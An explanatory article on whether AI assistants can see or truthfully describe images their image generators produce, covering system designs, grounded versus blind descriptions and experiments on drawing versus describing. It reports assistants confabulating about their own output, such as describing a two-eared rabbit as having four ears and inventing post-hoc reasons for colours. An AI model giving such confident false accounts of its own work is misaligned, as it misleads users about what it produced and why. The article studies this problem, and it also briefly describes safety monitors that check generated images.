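# Do language models know what is in the images they generate? Access, self-report and confabulation

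## What happens when a language model makes a picture and is asked about it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT use a language model to write their replies, and many can also produce pictures on request. In the same conversation, users then ask what a picture shows, why it came out that way, or whether the assistant made it. The answers are equally fluent however the system works, but the language model that writes them (the assistant model) is often a different program from the one that produces the pixels (the image generator), and it may never have received the finished picture.

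Suppose a user asks for a picture of a dog wearing a scarf on a beach, without saying what colour the scarf should be. The resulting picture shows a red scarf. When the user asks what colour the scarf is and why, the assistant model writes that it is blue, to match the sea.

The dog is an invented example, but similar cases have occurred. Davis (2024), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, asked ChatGPT for a rabbit with four ears and got a picture of a rabbit with two, with text saying it had four. When he objected, ChatGPT produced another two-eared rabbit and described it as "now with four long ears as requested". ChatGPT was running GPT-4o in November 2024, and newer generators may well draw the ears correctly. The case is still relevant to the scarf because the text confidently described something the picture didn't show.

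### From the request to the reply

The user's request enters the assistant model's context, which is everything the model can read when it writes its next reply, including earlier messages, tool results and any images the system passes back. In one common arrangement, the model then writes a prompt for the image generator, and this prompt can include details the user never mentioned. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The request leaves it slightly unclear which animal wears the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm.

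For the dog, assume that the prompt adds a golden retriever, some waves and a knitted texture, and still no colour. (Had it asked for a blue scarf, the story would be different. The context would then hold a written record of the choice, and the generator would simply have failed to follow it.)

So the red has to come from somewhere else. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed determines the noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) measured the seed's effect on two older diffusion models, using about 46 million pictures and 1,024 seeds for every prompt. It found that a classifier could tell from a picture alone which seed had produced it more than 99.9% of the time. With some seeds, one of the models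 tended to produce grey pictures whatever the prompt. A user who got one of those seeds would probably get a grey scarf, and the sea in the prompt would not be the reason.

The generator turns noise into a red scarf using patterns from its training data, and it has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves unspecified. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, give the example of "a photo of flowers", where the model must infer a colour from the random noise. To find where in the network this happens, they generated pictures from prompts that left some attribute open, labelled the pictures with a separate classifier, and checked how well the generator's activations (the numbers inside the network while it runs) predicted the label. Activations predicted it better just after the layers where regions of the emerging picture exchange information with one another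 than just after the layers that bring in the prompt's text. Intervening on a few of the more predictive layers also changed the outcome. Their main tests concerned the gender, age and race of people in the pictures, so applying the result to scarves takes some extrapolation, but it fits the idea that the generator settles an unrequested colour while making the picture and leaves no trace of it in the text.

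There is some evidence about when a generator's activations begin to reveal details of the final image. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from activations at steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run. Half of the evaluation questions concerned details the prompt had left open, such as the colour of the letter when the whole prompt was "capital letter a". Answers about layout and lighting were already comparatively stable at step 6, while answers about colour improved considerably after that, most sharply between steps 6 and 13. Without the activations, the same model did badly throughout. The exact timing is tentative, because the study tested only one generator and used another language model to grade the answers without checking its grades against human ones.

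The generator therefore probably represents the scarf as red well before the picture is finished, and a suitable instrument can read this. Training the instrument took about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs. An ordinary assistant model has nothing like it, and a generator that runs as a tool returns an image file without the generator's activations.

When the user then asks about the colour, the assistant model writes its reply from the context, which certainly contains the request and usually the prompt. Whether it also contains the picture depends on the product, and published system designs differ on this. The picture has to be added to the context, and a developer posting on OpenAI's forum as kingkong-dev, in *Do OpenAI API accept image or files as role 'assistant'*, had built a chatbot with an image tool but could not work out how to do this. Without the picture, the assistant model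 has only text that mentions a beach, a dog and a scarf of no stated colour, plus general knowledge about how people talk about pictures. From these, "Blue, to match the sea" is a plausible reply, whatever colour the scarf is in the picture.

### Tools, unified models and drawing in code

The account so far assumes that the assistant model calls a separate image generator as a tool and passes it only a written prompt. ChatGPT worked this way with DALL·E 3. AI Weirdness' *Hidden 3D Pictures* describes ChatGPT sending DALL·E 3 a description of a "magic eye" picture, in which a hidden shape appears when the viewer's eyes relax. ChatGPT then wrote a caption inviting the viewer to discover a dolphin that the picture did not properly hide.

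A unified multimodal model learns both to read images and to produce them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation in GPT-4o as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of the model, in contrast to the DALL·E 3 series. Calling a model unified does not establish that it knows what it drew, because the term covers several different designs. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes models that turn images into tokens (small units, like pieces of words) and predict them one after another along with text; models in which one network processes both text and images but makes the image by diffusion; and models in which a language model that can read images passes its internal states through a small connecting network to a diffusion model. In the last design, the language model still hands the work to a separate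 component. It passes numbers instead of a sentence, which may carry more detail, but in the design as described, no information about the finished image returns to the language model.

Even a single network can have separate components for reading images and drawing them. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers a language model can process. *What Generation Knows* (2026) reports that many unified models use one encoder for reading, tuned to the meaning of a scene, and a different one for drawing, tuned to visual detail. It also reports persistent gaps between the models' reading and drawing abilities. In a model that draws token by token, the tokens of the red scarf can stay in the context, so a later reply can in principle depend on them, though whether it does has to be tested.

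The language model can also draw by itself, in text. It can arrange letters and punctuation into a shape, or write code in a format such as SVG, which lists shapes with their positions and colours for another program to turn into a picture. In SVG, the scarf is a line of code with "red" in it. The model wrote that line and can read it back, so it can get the colour right without seeing the picture. It is harder for the model to tell whether the red shape is around the dog's neck or near its tail, because it has to infer this from dozens of coordinates. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) addresses this by rendering the unfinished drawing after each fragment of code and returning the image to the model before it writes the next fragment.

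### What, why and who

A user who asks "Why did you make the scarf blue?" assumes that the scarf is blue, that there was a reason for the colour, and that the system they are asking made it blue. Each assumption needs separate evidence.

A correct answer about what the picture shows has to depend on the image or on something that fully determines it, such as the SVG code. Who made the picture doesn't matter, so any other model that can read images, or any person, could look at the file and report a red scarf.

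The pixels are little help in explaining why the scarf is red, because a red scarf looks the same whether somebody asked for red or the noise happened to lead there. A correct explanation has to depend on the prompt and on what the generator did with it. In this example, the best available explanation is that the prompt named no colour and the generator filled one in. An assistant model with the prompt in its context could write that. Explaining why this noise led to red when different noise would not have requires access to the generator's workings, and even researchers with that access are only beginning to find such explanations.

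Whether this model made the picture is a question about the picture's history. To answer it, the model may rely on a record, such as the tool call still in the context, or possibly on a trace in the picture that marks its origin. If the user saves the picture of the dog and uploads it a week later in a new conversation, the pixels are the same but the record may be gone. "This model" is also ambiguous in a tool-based system, because the assistant model wrote the prompt and the generator made the image. If the assistant says "I made this", the claim is partly true, roughly as it would be if an art director said it.

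### True, grounded and introspective

A description is grounded if it depends on the image, so that a different image would have produced a different description. It is blind if the model produces it from the prompt and general knowledge, without using the image. Swapping the image can distinguish the two. For example, a prompt might ask for a blue scarf and the model might draw a red one. If a tester then replaces the red scarf with a green one, keeps the conversation the same and asks again, a model giving grounded descriptions will answer green, assuming it reads colours properly, while a model giving blind ones will still answer blue.

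A blind reply can still be true. If the noise had happened to lead to a blue scarf, the reply "blue" would have been correct but just as blind. Lucky guesses like this are common because pictures are predictable. A blind description of a dog on a beach will mention sand, sea and daylight, and will usually be right. To account for this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave each picture-specific question to a language model without the picture, and discarded 12,623 questions about unprompted details because the model had guessed the answer correctly and with high confidence. A reply can also be only partly blind, for example if it is grounded about the dog's breed but not about its scarf.

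"To match the sea" is a post-hoc justification, a reason composed after the fact that need not match what caused the output. Nothing in the example matched the scarf to the sea or to anything else. If the picture is passed back to the assistant model, it may write that the scarf is red, to stand out against the sand. The colour now comes from the image, but the reason is still unsupported. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what caused the output. Both reasons are unfaithful, while the answer that the prompt specified no colour is more faithful.

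Confabulation is a false or unsupported account given as fact, with no intent to deceive. The term has long been used in the study of people, who also give confident reasons for choices that had other causes. Both "blue" and "to match the sea" fit this definition, but the red scarf itself does not. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose "attribute hallucination" for a generator's habit of adding properties that the prompt never implied, such as making every wedding cake white. That is a useful name for a bias in generators, but any picture of a scarf must give it some colour and red was as good as any, so the error in the example is in the reply.

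An introspective report describes an internal state, is caused by that state, and does not rest on visible behaviour. The causal requirement is the same as for descriptions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it was trained to say so, without examining anything. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal connection between the state and the report for the report to count as introspection.

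Suppose now that the system passes the picture back and the assistant model correctly writes "red". This answer is grounded in perception, because the image goes through a vision encoder like any other image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that few would say a person who learns from a mirror that she is angry has introspected, though the face and the anger are both hers. Lindsey's definition likewise rules out self-reports that a model could have inferred from its own earlier outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains privileged access as access that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. The assistant has no such access here, since a second assistant with the same file would do just as well. Looking at the picture is also a better way to find out the scarf's colour than introspection.

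An introspective report about the scarf would have to be about something else. The assistant model's activations may have represented a blue scarf while it was writing the prompt, even though the prompt didn't include the word "blue". If that state later caused the reply "I had a blue one in mind", the reply would be a candidate for introspection, and it would be true even though the scarf in the picture is red.

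## What published system designs let the model see

The assistant model can report a red scarf by looking only if the system returns the picture to it after the image generator finishes. Companies publish a fair amount about how a request becomes a prompt and then a picture, but less about how the picture gets back to the assistant model. Most of what they publish about this last step is for developers who want to display or edit a picture, and it often leaves unclear whether the assistant model sees the picture.

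### The way back in OpenAI's and xAI's tools

OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes two ways to generate an image. A developer can send a prompt directly to an image model, without an assistant model, or converse with an assistant model and give it image generation as a tool. The guide's examples of the second method specify GPT-6 Astra as the assistant model and, in a separate field, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst as the image generator. OpenAI charges for the assistant model's tokens in addition to the image.

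According to OpenAI's *Image generation* tool page, which has the same title as the guide, a GPT Image model always makes the picture, even when the assistant model is GPT-4o, although OpenAI has described GPT-4o's image generation as native to the model. The two names could refer to networks that share some or all of their weights (the numbers a network learns in training). The interface treats them as separate models and doesn't show developers how much they share.

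When the picture is ready, the tool returns a record whose `result` field holds the picture as a long string of characters. A language model cannot in practice see a scarf in that string, so the system has to turn it back into an image and run it through a vision encoder. Another field, `revised_prompt`, holds the prompt as the assistant model rewrote it, including any details it added to the user's request. If the user named no colour and `revised_prompt` contains "a blue scarf", the assistant model chose blue. But the field records only the request sent to the generator, so the model cannot tell from it if the scarf came out red.

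The picture can also stay in the conversation for later edits. If a developer continues from the previous response or sends back the image's ID, the user can then write "Now make it look realistic". OpenAI says the interface accepts image inputs and outputs "within context". If a developer forces an edit when there is no image in the context, they get an error.

These facts show that the system keeps the picture, but not that the assistant model reads it, because an edit only requires the image generator to have the file. If the user writes "make the scarf green", the assistant model can pass on the instruction with the image's ID, and the generator can find the scarf and recolour it. The new picture may be exactly what the user wanted, even though the assistant model never learned that the scarf had been red. If the user then asks what colour it was before, the assistant model has to guess.

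The assistant model may well read the picture, however. Current assistant models accept images, and in one of the guide's examples GPT-6 Astra receives four product photographs to combine into a gift basket. A system that can read those could easily read its own generated pictures in the same way. The documentation is compatible with both designs, whether or not the model reads the picture.

A developer who needs to be certain that the model sees the returned picture can send it back as an ordinary input image, as the guide does with the four photographs. The vision encoder then processes it, but because the picture arrives in the user's message, the conversation suggests that the user supplied it.

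Token counts offer a less direct check. A picture that passes through the vision encoder uses input tokens, and OpenAI reports token use with its responses. A developer could ask the same question with and without the earlier picture in the conversation and compare the assistant model's input token counts. A much higher count with the picture would suggest that the model had received it, though the model's answer might still not depend on it.

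xAI's arrangement is similar. As xAI's *Image Generation Tool* explains, the assistant model Grok decides when to call the tool, writes the prompt and picks the picture's proportions, and a separate image model, Grok Imagine, makes the picture. The returned record includes the prompt Grok wrote, which xAI recommends for "understanding and debugging what was generated". This would help a developer who wonders why the dog is a golden retriever. It wouldn't help with the scarf, since the prompt in that example gives no colour.

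Grok can also generate a picture and then edit it within a single request. It could plan both steps from the start, for example to draw a dog and then turn the drawing into a watercolour, so the edit doesn't show that Grok looks at the picture in between. xAI does document one case where the result of one tool shapes the next step, but that result is text. Grok searches the web for the latest World Cup winner and uses the answer to write the prompt for a poster. For pictures, xAI documents only that they come back alongside Grok's text reply and that Grok can edit them on later turns.

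### Planning and self-checking

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 with a "thinking" mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes this mode as adding reasoning and tool use to image generation, so the system can search the web, expand a basic prompt and make several images from one request. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) adds that the product can "double-check its output". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* lists output verification among the features of thinking mode, which OpenAI restricts to paying subscribers.

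These reports are the strongest published sign that something in an OpenAI product checks a picture for accuracy before the user sees it. If they are right, some component must read the picture to compare it with the request, but most of the important details are missing. The checker could be the assistant model, the image generator or a third program. It might look only for misspelt words on a poster and ignore the scarf. Even a thorough check would accept a red scarf, since the request left the colour open. The assistant model can draw on the checker's notes or the picture in a later reply only if the system keeps them in the model's context. The only inspection of the finished picture that the system card describes is for safety.

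The Next Web reports that OpenAI called Images 2.0 a "generalist model" and declined to specify whether it works by diffusion, token by token, or by a mixture. OpenAI states that GPT Image models before GPT-Image-2 first produce specialised image tokens, 1,056 for a square picture at medium quality and 4,160 at high quality. The model that produced those tokens could in principle use them when it later describes the picture. However, the tool returns a picture file to the conversation, and OpenAI does not describe passing the tokens to the assistant model.

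OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, published on 8 September 2026, is mainly about editing. The new version is better at changing only what the user asked for and at keeping earlier changes through later edits. Users can also attach comments to particular places in a picture. The post makes no claim about self-checking. Precise editing is good evidence that the image generator can read a picture, but it doesn't show whether the assistant model does.

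One safety test for version 2.5 shows how much the two models' knowledge could differ. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes testing the image models on biology and cybersecurity questions. Because these models answer in pictures, OpenAI told them to draw an image containing their working and a final answer, then graded the answer in the image. An image generator can therefore put the result of a calculation into a picture even when that result isn't in the prompt. If a user asked about the answer, a separate assistant model that hadn't read the picture would have to solve the problem again and might reach a different answer.

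OpenAI announced Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes a "complexity" setting that lets developers control how much the model plans a scene before generating it. A plan could well contain the words "red scarf", and if that text reached the assistant model, it would have a record of the colour without seeing the picture. Mediasat also reports that developers can export finished pictures as SVG. An assistant model that received the file could read the colours from its code. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) adds that the product can retain reference images, so users don't have to upload them each time. This helps supply pictures to the generator but has no direct bearing on how finished pictures reach the assistant model.

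Google's image models seem to plan in a similar way. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* describes reasoning before generation as a capability that Images 2.0 shares with Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's Gemini image models. Because this reasoning happens before the picture exists, a model can plan to draw a blue scarf and still produce a red one.

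### Two encoders in one model

Researchers can inspect open unified models directly. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro is a useful example because it handles reading images and generating them separately within one system.

When a user uploads a photograph of a dog, Janus-Pro's reading encoder converts it into a sequence of numerical features, one set for each small patch. A small connecting network then translates these features into a form the language model accepts, and the model writes its reply with both the features and the user's question in its context.

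To draw a picture, the language model reads the prompt and predicts a series of codes from a fixed list, each standing for a patch of the picture. Each predicted code goes back into the language model through another connecting network, so that the next patch can fit the ones before it. When the series is complete, a decoder turns the codes into pixels. Drawing also has its own encoder, which converts training pictures into codes so that the language model can learn to predict them. This encoder is meant to preserve enough detail to rebuild a picture.

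When Janus-Pro has finished drawing a red scarf, it has produced drawing codes but no reading features. It learned to answer questions about pictures from reading features and to use drawing codes to continue a drawing. To describe the scarf the way it was trained to, the system has to turn the codes into pixels, run the pixels through the reading encoder and place the resulting features in the context. The model then processes its own picture as it would an uploaded photograph. If the system skips this step, the codes may still be in the context and might influence the reply, but the model wasn't trained to put them into words.

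A model that re-encodes its own picture may also miss details that its drawing side represents. *What Generation Knows* compared the reading and drawing sides of six open unified models, including Janus-Pro, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small respect, such as an object's attributes or the number of objects. The researchers measured how strongly each side's representation responded to the difference, and corrected for its response to a meaningless change of about the same size in the same place. The drawing side was more sensitive to all four kinds of change they tested, in all six models. Changes that only the drawing side picked up were also more common than changes that only the reading side picked up. The drawing side's advantage was larger for some kinds of change, including changes to attributes such as a scarf's colour.

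The same researchers then trained models to consult a compressed version of the drawing-side information while answering questions. These models outperformed models given ordinary training on the same data in all 15 comparisons, with average gains of about 3.6 to 6 percentage points depending on the benchmark. This suggests the information was available but the models weren't making full use of it. However, the benchmarks asked about existing pictures, so they don't show whether the method would help a model describe something it had just drawn.

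### Filters between the request and the picture

Other components may see the picture even if the assistant model never does. In Images 2.0, safety classifiers first evaluate the request and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A separate "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI also calls a monitor, can read both text and images. It checks everything that goes into the generator, then checks the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it. OpenAI documents that the monitor reads every finished picture, but does not document this for the assistant model.

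An OpenAI test gives a rough idea of how much the picture adds to the prompt. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures through the standard mode, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the pictures broke the rules. The check on prompts would have caught 529 of these. The check on images would have caught 598, including 129 that the prompt check missed. In thinking mode, only the image check would have caught 184 of 464 forbidden pictures, or about 40%. The prompt check may have missed some of these because it was the weaker checker, and the prompts were unusual. Still, the results suggest that a picture can contain something a reader of the prompt would not expect.

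Thinking mode produced forbidden pictures in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. OpenAI attributes this to training the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. The user then gets a picture that deliberately differs from the request. If the assistant model made the change when it wrote the prompt, the change should appear in the prompt. If the image system made the change later, an assistant model that hadn't seen the picture might describe something the system had left out. A product can also rewrite prompts for other reasons without telling the user, and "Cases from products in use" covers the measured effects.

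When OpenAI's filters block an image request, the developer's program receives an error that may include the stage of the block (input, output or unknown) and a broad category such as violence or harassment. OpenAI withholds the classifier's internal labels and scores, and advises most developers to show users a generic message. The guide's sample code catches the error and prints a hint for the user.

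That procedure does not require anyone to inform the assistant model. If the program resumes the conversation without adding the error, the context contains a request and no picture. If the user then asks what went wrong, the assistant model could blame a technical fault or a content rule equally fluently. When the block happens at the output stage, a picture did exist and the monitor checked it, but an assistant model that tried to describe the picture would be describing the prompt.

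### How accurate a blind description can be

Blind descriptions can be right, but only up to a certain rate. Let X be the image, P everything in the assistant model's context that bears on it (usually the prompt), R the reply, and F a feature that P leaves open, such as the colour of the scarf. Then p(f | P) is the probability that the generator gives F the value f when it works from P. If it draws a red scarf 70% of the time from the same prompt, p(red | P) is 0.7.

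Suppose the reply depends only on P, apart from the random choices a language model makes when it picks its words. Those choices have no connection with the random noise in the image generator. Once P is fixed, then, knowing what the image looks like doesn't help anyone predict the reply, and knowing the reply doesn't help anyone predict the image. In the language of probability, R and X are independent given P. This means that the chance of the reply being "red" and the scarf also being red is just the two separate chances multiplied together. Adding up the products for all the possible colours gives the accuracy of the reply:

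Pr(R = F | P) = Σ Pr(R = f | P) × p(f | P) ≤ the largest value of p(f | P)

The inequality holds because the sum is an average of the generator's probabilities for each colour, weighted by how often the assistant model names that colour. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it. If the assistant model sometimes names no colour, the weights add up to less than one and the accuracy can only be lower.

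Suppose the generator draws the scarf red 70 times in 100, blue 20 times and green 10 times. An assistant model that always answers "red" is right 70% of the time without seeing the pictures. If it always answers "blue", it is right 20% of the time. If it names the colours at random in the same proportions as the generator draws them, it is right 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). It cannot get above 70% by reasoning about the prompt alone.

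The limit falls quickly when a description covers several open details. Suppose the dog faces left in 60% of the pictures, a boat is on the horizon in half of them, and these details are independent of each other and of the scarf. The best blind description then gets all three right 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5).

The assistant model can reach 70% on the scarf only if it has learned that this generator usually makes the scarf red. It might have learned that in training, for example from captions of the generator's earlier pictures. Anyone else who had studied the generator's output could make the same guess. But the tendency is the same for every picture the generator makes from that prompt, so the assistant model will also answer "red" for the 30 blue and green scarves, and be wrong each time. Users may be most likely to ask about those pictures, since people often ask when something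 in a picture surprises them.

Blind descriptions become more accurate as prompts get more detailed and generators get better at following them, even though the model still can't see the picture. If a planning stage writes "a red scarf" into the prompt, and the generator follows that instruction 95 times in 100, a blind reply can be right about the scarf 95% of the time. The remaining errors occur when the generator fails to follow the prompt, as it did with the two-eared rabbits that ChatGPT described to Davis as having four ears.

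P must also include any indirect clues from the image. A user might remark that the red looks lovely, or the program might pass on a notice that the filters blocked the output for violence. Both depend on the image, so a reply based on them contains some information about it. The formula still holds, but its probabilities must account for the clue.

Testers can use the limit by generating many pictures from one prompt to estimate how often each colour appears, then questioning the assistant model about new ones. Over 100 new pictures, always answering "red" would be right about 70 times, and rarely more than 80. An assistant model that was right 95 times would almost certainly have some information about the pictures. A score of 70 is harder to interpret, because a model that always answers "red" and one that sees the pictures but reads colours badly could both get it. Swapping the image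 can distinguish the two, as described in "Experiments that test whether a description comes from the image".

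## Experiments that compare drawing with describing from memory

Several groups have tested whether models can describe things they can draw from memory, and the descriptions have usually been much worse than the drawings. It seems reasonable to expect that a unified multimodal model could put into words what it tends to draw, because that knowledge is somewhere in its own weights. An assistant model that never receives the picture can still guess well about the scarf if it knows what the generator tends to draw.

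Even before today's unified models, researchers suspected that a model may not understand what it can create. Peter West and colleagues named this the "generative AI paradox" in 2023, playing on the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand". *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the same remark as a guiding idea for testing whether drawing helps models answer questions. Feynman treated creation as necessary for understanding, but a generative model may be able to create something and still not understand it.

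### Nine film posters

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in words. The posters included those for *The Matrix*, *Back to the Future* and the second Harry Potter film. They used the web version of ChatGPT from 22 August 2025 and checked by hand that it did not search the web. Film posters suit this test because web pages often show a poster next to the film's title but seldom describe it in detail.

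The drawings were close copies of the originals, apart from the actors' faces. The descriptions were much worse. ChatGPT wrote that the Harry Potter poster shows Harry holding a lit wand, with Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy behind him and a phoenix at the bottom. On the real poster Harry holds a sword, and the other three characters and the phoenix do not appear. They do not appear in ChatGPT's drawing either. The researchers call this combination modal aphasia: a model can draw something accurately but fails to describe it in words from memory. (In people, aphasia is an inability to produce or understand language.)

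The researchers graded drawings and descriptions with the same rubric. To create it, they had Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, compare each drawing and each description with the original poster, note any details it considered relevant, and merge its notes. The Harry Potter rubric lists 13 things that should be present, such as the sword and the elf Dobby's face in the lower left corner, and four that should not, namely the three extra characters and the phoenix. Claude then marked every item for both versions. An error could be an omission, a "minor hallucination" (a wrong detail, such as a wand for a sword) or a "major hallucination" (an invented character or object). Because the grading was noisy, the researchers repeated it three times for each poster and checked and corrected all the rubrics by hand. They allowed slight changes to faces, and the only printed text they graded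 was the title.

ChatGPT's descriptions failed 45% of the rubric items on average, and the drawings failed about 6%. About three quarters of the descriptions' errors were hallucinations, although the prompt included an instruction not to mention anything absent from the poster. Major hallucinations occurred only in the descriptions.

The rubric somewhat exaggerates the difference. It can include an item forbidding an invention only after the grader has found that invention in a drawing or a description. All the inventions came from the descriptions, so the descriptions were almost bound to fail those items. The gap is still large without the 21 items that forbid inventions. In the published counts for one of the three grading runs, the descriptions failed 43 of the remaining 122 items (35%) and the drawings failed six (5%).

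The researchers also selected for good drawings. They chose posters that the model had memorised well, and when ChatGPT offered several drawings, they kept the most accurate. They left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two versions of Grok because these could not reproduce the posters at all. This selection makes sense for showing that modal aphasia exists, since a model that cannot draw a poster has no visual knowledge of it to put into words. But nine favourable cases in one product don't show how common modal aphasia is. OpenAI has also since replaced both the language model and the image generator.

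A more basic doubt about the ChatGPT result is that OpenAI has not published how GPT-5 and its image generator fit together. Aerni and colleagues think the two share a representation of text and images, partly because ChatGPT could edit a picture accurately over several messages, but they allow that GPT-5 may call a separate sub-model. If so, and if only the image generator had learned the posters, it would be unsurprising that GPT-5 could not describe them, because the experiment would be comparing two programs that had learned different things.

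### Training only the language model

To get around this problem, the researchers used two open unified models, Janus-Pro and the smaller Harmon. Unlike Janus-Pro, Harmon draws by filling in a masked image over several rounds. In both, a language model (the backbone) sits between the components that encode and decode images. The researchers trained only the backbone on new pictures and kept the weights of all other components fixed.

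The models must therefore have stored whatever they learned about the new pictures in the backbone, which also writes their text. This rules out an explanation that remained possible for ChatGPT, that a separate image component had memorised the pictures and the language model only passed it a name. The backbone might still store a fact in a form that the model can use for drawing but not for answering questions.

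The first set of pictures was 600 synthetic portraits, each with a made-up name such as Halsey Welson, covering every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. The models learned to draw each portrait from the name alone. Another model then read the four attributes off the drawings, and the researchers asked the trained models multiple-choice questions about the same people. The answers were barely more accurate than guessing, which would get about 20% right, while the drawings were about three times as accurate as the answers. Attributes that a model drew more accurately were not, in general, the ones it described more accurately.

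A model might pass the drawing test by memorising whole portraits, without learning eye colour as a separate feature. To address this, the second set used 840 abstract images, each combining a shape, a position, a background colour and a pattern, with an invented word for every option ("leamasifer" meant triangle). The researchers trained the models on 672 of the combinations and held back 168. Both models drew the held-back combinations with high accuracy, so they had learned what each word looks like in an image. But they did poorly when asked what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its images, but its verbal answers about position were right less often than the 25% expected from guessing. Its answers about shape were right about 23% of the time, against 14% for guessing.

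The multiple-choice format should have helped the models, since it let them guess and showed them the possible answers. The training also hadn't obviously damaged their language ability, as their scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same or rose slightly. Harmon is a less convincing case because it often gave incoherent answers, which the researchers discarded instead of counting as wrong. In a control test, they replaced the person's name with a written description, giving the attributes in German so that Harmon couldn't just match words. Harmon did not do well, but it clearly beat guessing, so it could answer some questions of this kind when the facts were in its context.

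However, the training went in only one direction, pairing names with pictures but never stating in text what colour Halsey Welson's eyes were. Text-only language models have a similar weakness called the "reversal curse", where a model trained on "A is B" often fails when asked the reverse question. Aerni and colleagues suspect a similar cause here, since training data tends to contain one form of a fact much more often than the other.

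### Questions with two ways to answer

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a test of 646 questions, each with one version that calls for an answer in words and another that calls for a picture. For example, a model must name the animal commonly used in cancer research because of its genetic similarity to humans, and separately draw it. Other questions involve counting, editing a picture or reasoning. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample of 200.

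The researchers summarise each model's results in a gap score from 0 to 100. They first estimate two abilities for the model, θ_words and θ_pictures, and a difficulty β for each way of answering. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. The size of the difference between the two abilities, D = |θ_words − θ_pictures|, gives a preliminary gap G = D / (1 + D). The researchers then adjust it to get the final gap G′:

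ln(G′ / (1 − G′)) = ln(G / (1 − G)) + 2f − 2s

Here f is the share of questions the model got wrong both ways, and s is the share it got right both ways. The score is G′ multiplied by 100.

The adjustment makes a big difference. Two models with D = 1 both have a G of 0.5, but one that gets 60% of the questions right both ways and 10% wrong both ways scores 27, while one that gets 10% right both ways and 60% wrong both ways scores 73. A high gap score can therefore mean that a model is bad at answering in both words and pictures. Bagel, an open unified model, scores 85 on the counting questions, where it is right 17% of the time in words and 8% in pictures.

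The underlying percentages are easier to interpret, so the table gives them for the world-knowledge questions. The last column gives the gap score for the whole test.

| Model | Right in words (%) | Right in pictures (%) | Right both ways (%) | Overall gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 87.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 62.9 |
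| Bagel | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 71.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2 | 35.5 | 29.9 | 89.5 |

The GPT-Image-1 row may describe two models, because OpenAI's written answers in the paper's illustrated examples come from GPT-5-mini. The published results also contain at least one mistake. They list UniPic2 as answering 7.9% of the reasoning questions correctly both in writing and in pictures, but only 3.9% correctly in pictures, which is impossible. Small differences between models therefore deserve little weight.

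The percentages suggest that whether Bagel answers a question correctly in words is only weakly related to whether it does so in pictures. If the two were unrelated, Bagel would get about 51.6% of the world-knowledge questions right both ways (0.882 × 0.585). It actually got 52.2%. A connection would have been easier to see on the editing questions, because Bagel made more mistakes in words, but there the expected figure is 44.8% and the actual figure is 46.4%.

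In this table the models do better in words than in pictures, the opposite of the poster result. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Aerni and colleagues picked things that people often show but seldom describe, while GapEval's questions cover animals, landmarks and authors, which people write about at length. A model may also have the right answer, a mouse, and still draw it poorly. Even within GapEval, OmniGen2 did better in pictures on the editing questions, with 56% right compared with 10% in words. Many GapEval questions also include an image, so they test image understanding as well as memory.

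Wang and colleagues then tested whether changing how a model names objects also changes how it draws them, and vice versa. They took about 50 pairs of common objects, such as a camera and a microwave, and trained models to swap them, either by calling a picture of a camera a microwave or by drawing a camera when asked for a microwave. Training on naming sharply raised the naming scores of Bagel and OmniGen2 but left their drawings almost unchanged. Training a third model, Show-o, on drawing improved its drawing much more than its naming. The models tended to keep the old association in the untrained task. When the researchers taught the models about 100 obscure people, places and organisms, a little of the new knowledge carried over between naming and drawing.

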